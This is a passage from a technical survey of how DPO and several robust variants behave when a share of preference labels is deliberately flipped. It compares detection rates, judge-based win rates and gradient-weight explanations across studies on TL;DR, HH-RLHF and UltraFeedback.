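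Comparisons on data without added flips are mixed. In a test of ROPO's parts, Liang and colleagues report a win rate of 89.2 percent for its loss without the filtering step and 90.6 percent for DPO. The gap is about 11 of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and the DPO figure came from a model that another group had already published. Luo and colleagues found worse ranking but no loss in answer quality. After two epochs, DPO matched 66.7 percent of held-out labels, compared with 65.1 percent for RW-DPO and 64.0 percent for PLC-DPO, which also corrects suspicious labels. But a reward model scored RW-DPO's answers above DPO's in 52.8 percent of comparisons, and PLC-DPO's above DPO's in 53.8 percent. The training data came from UltraFeedback, which probably contains labeling errors, so these gains may come from weakening wrong labels as well as from giving less weight to hard pairs.

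## What experiments with flipped labels show

To test these methods, researchers swap the labels of a known share of pairs in an existing dataset, train a model on the altered data and judge its answers. Because they know which pairs they swapped, they can also check whether those pairs get the largest gradient weights.

### Are the heaviest pairs flipped?

DPO's loss and its gradient weight both rise as the margin falls, so the pairs with the highest loss also have the largest weight. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, after randomly swapping some of the labels. About 34 percent of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth of the training data were flipped, compared with 60 percent for a policy trained with ROPO. The paper uses flip rates of 20 and 40 percent, and these results are probably for 20 percent, because at 40 percent even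 a random fifth of the pairs would contain more flips than DPO's highest-loss fifth did.

When 20 percent of the labels were flipped, flipped pairs were 1.7 times as common among the pairs with the largest DPO gradient weights as in the whole dataset. The weight curve predicts a difference in this direction, but two thirds of the pairs with the largest weights still had their original label. The losses of clean and flipped pairs also became more similar from the first epoch to the second, as expected if the policy was memorizing flipped labels. However, the second epoch used the policy from the first as its reference model, so its margins did not include what the policy had already learned.

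Luo and colleagues found a similar overlap with their method, RW-DPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. β was 0.01, and they repeated each run with three random seeds. RW-DPO flags a pair when its margin is far enough below zero. In the second epoch, its flags compared with the actual swaps as follows:

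| Flip rate | Pairs flagged | Flipped pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Share of flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 15% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

The method missed about 70 percent of the flips, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped. Existing errors in UltraFeedback make the method's precision look somewhat worse than it was. If 10 percent of the original labels were wrong and another 10 percent of all labels were flipped at random, only half of the resulting wrong labels would be flips, so even a perfect detector would have a precision of 50 percent. At a flip rate of 30 percent, its precision would be 79 percent.

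Flipped pairs are much easier to detect when true preferences are strong. Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews, scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They flipped 40 percent of the 10,000 training labels. After training with Hölder-DPO at its default setting, γ = 2, they flagged the 24 percent of pairs with the lowest margins, and 93 percent of those were flipped. At γ = 1, where a flipped pair outweighs a clean one by as much as under DPO, they flagged 25 percent of the pairs, and only 64 percent of those were flipped. The weight curve therefore affects how well the trained policy's margins separate flipped pairs from clean ones.

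They also report near-perfect detection on a dialogue dataset, but GPT-4 had written the preferred answers in that dataset, so a policy could identify a flipped pair by its style.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same dependence on strong preferences. When only pairs with a true reward difference of at least 1.5 were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 70 percent of the flipped pairs, and 83 percent of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. When the minimum difference was 4.5, these figures rose to 98 percent and 94 percent.

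The task also affects how well log-ratios distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch while a small network set each pair's weight from the policy's log-ratios. The network was trained without information about which labels were right. Its training signal was whether the policy's preference between two answers stayed the same after the prompt was translated into Chinese and back. With 20 percent of labels flipped on TL;DR, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40 percent flipped on the HH-RLHF dialogues, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the log-ratios hardly separated the two groups.

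With repeated training, a policy can also learn doubtful labels as fast as reliable ones. Zhu and colleagues tracked the loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 128 pairs from HH-RLHF for 30 training steps. They split the pairs into halves by how clearly the initial model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. A reward model agreed with 83 percent of the labels in the clearer half and 59 percent in the other, but the DPO loss fell almost identically in both. The policy probably saw each pair several times because there were so few, so this result may not hold for a single pass through a large dataset.

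### How much do flips cost DPO?

Liang and colleagues measured the damage for two models and three datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For TL;DR, it compared 500 summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. DPO's win rates, in percent, were:

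| Model and dataset | β | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 0.1 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 0.1 | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 0.5 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 0.5 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

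Swapping 40 percent of the labels lowered performance by 4 to 8 points on dialogue and 13 to 22 points on summaries. The larger β on TL;DR makes the weights of clean and flipped pairs separate sooner, so the gradient weight may explain part of the difference. But the tasks and opponents also differ, and Liang and colleagues suggest that summarization is more sensitive to wrong labels because it is more objective.

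On TL;DR with 20 percent flips, win rates fell with longer training. Mistral's fell from 56.8 percent after one epoch to 48.6 percent after three, and Llama's fell from 42.4 to 39.2 percent. Without added flips, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0 percent after one epoch to 53.6 percent after two. The standard error of a win rate on 500 summaries is about 2 points, so chance alone could explain Llama's decline, but Mistral's is large enough to suggest real harm from repeated training on flipped pairs.

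Luo and colleagues measured win rates against DPO trained for two epochs on the original labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts, and a score of 50 percent means a model does as well as this baseline. After two epochs, DPO scored 45.9 percent with 10 percent of the labels flipped, 41.7 percent with 20 percent flipped, and 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped.

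Much of this loss may come from dilution of the training signal, which would occur even if flipped and clean pairs always had equal weight. As noted earlier, a flip rate of ε would then reduce the net pull to 1 − 2ε of its original strength. By this measure, two epochs with 30 percent flips are worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 epochs on the original labels. One epoch with 10 percent flips is worth the same. Sorting all of their DPO runs by this number gives a smooth pattern:

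| Epochs | Flip rate | Equivalent epochs without flips | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0% |

This rough calculation ignores the extra randomness that flips add to each update, and the learning rate may have followed a different schedule in the shorter runs. Still, dilution alone predicts nearly the whole pattern. This is plausible because the small β probably kept most weights fairly close to 0.5. The experiment measures the overall harm from random flips well but provides little evidence about the harm from giving flipped pairs extra weight.

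On TL;DR, with β set to 0.5, further training lowered the win rate. Dilution of the training signal cannot explain this, because a diluted signal should still improve the policy, only more slowly.

Flipped labels can damage a model's answers while only slightly changing how it ranks responses. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, flipping 30 percent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs from 66.7 to just 65.3 percent after two epochs, while its win rate fell by 15.5 points. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, and random flips mostly shrink margins without changing their sign. Wu and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, from 63.6 percent without added flips to 61.3 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent and 55.2 percent at 40 percent.

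Liang and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that a 10 percent increase in the noise rate may cut DPO's win rate by 30 percent. None of the DPO results above shows a drop that steep.

### Random flips and patterned flips

Nearly all tests on language models swap labels at random, which real annotators are unlikely to do. Luo and colleagues compared different patterns of flips in simulations with a linear model, where they could measure the angle between the true preference direction and the fitted one. A smaller angle means that the model ranks more pairs correctly. The average angles were:

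| Which labels flip | Fit to correct labels | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, 10 to 40% | 8.6° | 21.9° | 21.7° |
| Mostly pairs with a certain irrelevant feature, 10 to 40% | 8.8° | 33.9° | 32.4° |
| Only pairs with a true difference of at least 3.5, 5 or 10% | 4.5° | 8.6° | 5.3° |

Under random flips, no method tested had an average angle below 21.4 degrees. Random flips make the direction harder to estimate from a limited number of pairs, and reweighting the pairs doesn't restore the lost information. However, RW-DPO estimated the strength of preferences better than DPO. Its overall error, which includes errors in scale as well as direction, was 0.38 times the size of the true parameters, compared with 0.63 for DPO.

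In the second pattern, the features had a skewed distribution, and an irrelevant feature made label errors more likely. These flips biased the fitted direction, and reweighting removed little of the bias. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the fitted direction was off by 58 degrees with DPO and 59 degrees with RW-DPO.

Reweighting helped most when only clear-cut pairs were flipped, as might happen with careless clicks. In that case, RW-DPO removed about four fifths of the extra error caused by the flips. The gradient weight should also matter most here, since under DPO a flipped pair with a margin size of 3.5 has 33 times the weight of a clean pair with the same margin size. However, the first two patterns had higher flip rates and weaker preferences, so the rows differ in more than which pairs were flipped. Luo and colleagues also tuned every method on correctly labeled validation data.

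### Does changing the weight help by itself?

Many robust methods change the gradient weight but also discard pairs, generate new responses or correct labels. An experiment has to change only the weight to measure its effect.

Liang and colleagues did this for ROPO with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They first replaced only the loss, then added the step that discards high-loss pairs, and finally added new responses for the discarded prompts. The win rates, again with GPT-4 as judge, were:

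| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With no added flips, ROPO's loss did slightly worse than DPO. It did 1.4 points better at a flip rate of 20 percent and 3.7 points better at 40 percent. The gradient-weight account predicts this pattern, in which the benefit appears only with flips and grows with them. But with 805 prompts, only the gap at 40 percent is larger than chance would usually produce. Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part of ROPO, but in this test it added less than changing the loss did at both flip rates.

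In a more direct test, Qu and colleagues multiplied each pair's DPO loss by σ(m). Their main method treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient weight becomes σ(m)σ(−m), the same as for the sigmoid loss. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA for one epoch on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. They then used GPT-5.1 to compare the model's answers to 800 test prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the same flipped data. The table gives the percentage of wins minus losses, so a positive number means the method beat DPO.

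| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% flips | HH-RLHF, 30% | HH-RLHF, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor σ(m) | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| Dr. DPO | 44 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| rDPO | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| Learned weights | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |

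Changing only the weight was enough to beat DPO in all six settings. Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, performed much like the fixed factor, as expected, because the two have nearly the same gradient at Dr. DPO's default setting.

rDPO gives flipped pairs more weight than DPO does, but it lowers the weight ratio, and it beat DPO every time. At a margin size of 2 with 10 percent flips, the ratio is lowest for the fixed factor and Dr. DPO, followed by rDPO, DPO and cDPO. At flip rates of 20 and 30 percent, the methods' performance follows the same order, from best to worst. At 40 percent, rDPO did about as well as the fixed factor and Dr. DPO.

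But a lower weight ratio also lets the margins grow further before clean and flipped pairs balance. The same ranking could therefore mean that judges prefer policies that have moved further from the reference. IPO, whose target margin is only ½, did worst at most of the flip rates. Without runs on unflipped data, we can't tell whether the benefit is specific to wrong labels or comes from larger margins in general.

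The two explanations also overlap in the Hölder-DPO experiments. Fujisawa and colleagues varied γ in the film-review test with 40 percent flips. The average sentiment score, where higher is better, was 0.898 at γ = 1, 0.942 at 2, 0.945 at 4, 0.956 at 6 and 0.947 at 8. The weight falls back toward zero under strong disagreement at all five values, so the absence of that fall can't explain the low score at γ = 1. The γ = 1 setting differs in its weight ratio, which is as high as DPO's. The ratio is 1 at γ = 2 and lower at higher values. Most of the improvement came from lowering the ratio to 1, and the scores above γ = 2 differ little.

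Fujisawa and colleagues also tested larger models on multilingual dialogues with 40 percent of the labels flipped. With GPT-4 as judge, Hölder-DPO won 63.1 percent of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64.7 percent with a 12-billion-parameter one. DPO won 58.0 and 60.2 percent, and Dr. DPO won 60.6 and 62.0 percent. Hölder-DPO's gains over DPO were moderate, about 5 points. rDPO did slightly worse than DPO in these tests. To save memory, the runs used LoRA and stored the model's parameters at reduced precision, which may affect how easily a policy memorizes flipped labels.

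The same loss can rank very differently from one paper to another. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the AlpacaFarm dataset with 30 percent of the labels flipped and found that cDPO beat DPO, with a win rate of 60.5 percent compared with 56.8. Liang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback and found the reverse for Mistral, with a win rate of 58.9 percent for cDPO and 82.7 for DPO. IPO did better than DPO in three of their six comparisons at that flip rate and worse in the other three. Differences in tuning or code can evidently matter as much as the shape of the weight curve.

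PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, had the best result in the AlpacaFarm test, 67.6 percent. It reduces the contribution of individual tokens when the policy assigns the rejected response's token an unusually high probability compared with the chosen one's. This changes the margin as well as the weight, so we can't tell from PORT's lead how much a different weight curve would achieve on its own.

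### Does the gain come from down-weighting flips?

A method can do well on flipped data without reducing the influence of the flipped pairs in particular. Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO in their tests on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates against two epochs of DPO on the original labels, in percent:

| Method | 1 epoch, no added flips | 1 epoch, 30% flips | 2 epochs, no added flips | 2 epochs, 10% flips | 2 epochs, 20% flips | 2 epochs, 30% flips |
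|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | – | 26.8 | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | – | 25.7 | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, flipped labels had almost no effect on the win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO. The two methods scored about the same, even though RW-DPO applied 2.4 to 3.2 times as much correction to a flipped pair as to a clean one, while PLC-DPO applied equal amounts to both. Correcting flipped pairs more than clean ones therefore doesn't seem necessary for a good result.

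This comparison has a weakness, because Luo and colleagues took RW-DPO's weights from the second epoch of training but recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from its final model. By then, the policy might have learned the flipped labels and lost the ability to recognize them. PLC-DPO's corrections might have targeted flipped pairs more accurately earlier in the run.

Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, and the gap was largest after a single epoch, at about 11 points. One possible reason is errors already in UltraFeedback. On the scale of equivalent epochs above, PLC-DPO's 48.5 percent after one epoch corresponds to about 1.85 epochs of DPO. Dilution from existing errors could explain this by itself only if about 23 percent of UltraFeedback's labels were wrong at random and PLC-DPO corrected all of them. That seems unlikely, particularly since Gao and colleagues gained less than one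 point by reversing suspicious labels in their study of difficult examples.

Accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs also gives reason to doubt that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO work mainly by protecting the policy from wrong labels. With 30 percent of labels flipped and two epochs of training, accuracy was 61.2 percent for RW-DPO and 61.0 percent for PLC-DPO, compared with 65.3 percent for DPO. If protection from wrong labels were the main reason the methods worked, they should have learned the correct order better than DPO did.

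Regularization that discourages large margins doesn't fit the results well either. cDPO discourages them by smoothing every label equally, and it did worse than DPO at every flip rate in the table. Down-weighting contradicted pairs has the opposite effect on margins.

A likelier explanation is that both methods speed up whatever the policy has started to learn. Pairs that contradict the policy slow it down, whether their labels are right or wrong, so reducing their influence lets it move faster in its current direction. That direction is usually good because most labels are correct. The effect also reinforces itself, since larger margins make the remaining contradictions easier to detect. This would explain both the early lead without added flips and the sharp improvement in the second epoch with 30 percent flips. It remains a hypothesis because Luo and colleagues didn't compare policies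 that had moved equally far from the reference.

Wu and colleagues measured how far Dr. DPO and DPO moved from the reference model. With Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and 40 percent of labels flipped, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answer to the dataset's chosen response 61.7 percent of the time and DPO's 49.0 percent, so the gain did not come from moving further from the reference. Without added flips, Dr. DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.7 percent. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so part of the difference may come from chance or from the judge.

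Unlike RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, Dr. DPO improved accuracy on test pairs. Without added flips, it was 2.6 points more accurate than DPO, and at a flip rate of 40 percent it was 3.6 points more accurate. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on the original data to errors already in HH-RLHF. Such errors are plausible, but if wrong labels were the main reason for the gain, flipping 40 percent of the labels should have increased it by more than 1 point.

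The clearest sign that wrong labels themselves matter comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared two kinds of noise when training on HH-RLHF. They either flipped 40 percent of labels at random or concentrated a similar level of noise on pairs whose responses were close in quality. DPO's win rate was nearly the same in both cases, at 53.4 and 53.5 percent. Dr. DPO improved on it by 8.4 points with random flips but by only 5.0 points with noise on close pairs. A policy can strongly favor the response that a flipped label marks as worse when that response is clearly better, but much less so when the two are close. If Dr. DPO merely sped up training, there would be less reason to expect its advantage to depend on which pairs were mislabeled.

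All of these win rates come from model judges. Wu and colleagues cite agreement of over 80 percent between GPT-4 and human judges on MT-bench, but a model judge can still be systematically biased. If it favors longer answers, for example, a method that makes the policy's answers longer faster than DPO does will score better even if it handles wrong labels no better. None of the trained models had more than 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might memorize flipped labels more quickly or recognize them more reliably.

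Researchers can also remove suspicious pairs before training instead of reweighting them. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO with Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to estimate that about 25 percent of the original labels in HH-RLHF, with no flips added, were wrong. The estimate is uncertain because the same method gave between 24 and 44 percent, depending on γ, in the film-review test, where the true rate was 40 percent. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, DPO trained on the remaining pairs still beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. The researchers read some of the removed pairs and found many harmful requests where both responses supplied the information instead of refusing. Neither order of the labels would teach the model to refuse in such cases, so the benefit may have come from removing poor comparisons rather than reversed ones.
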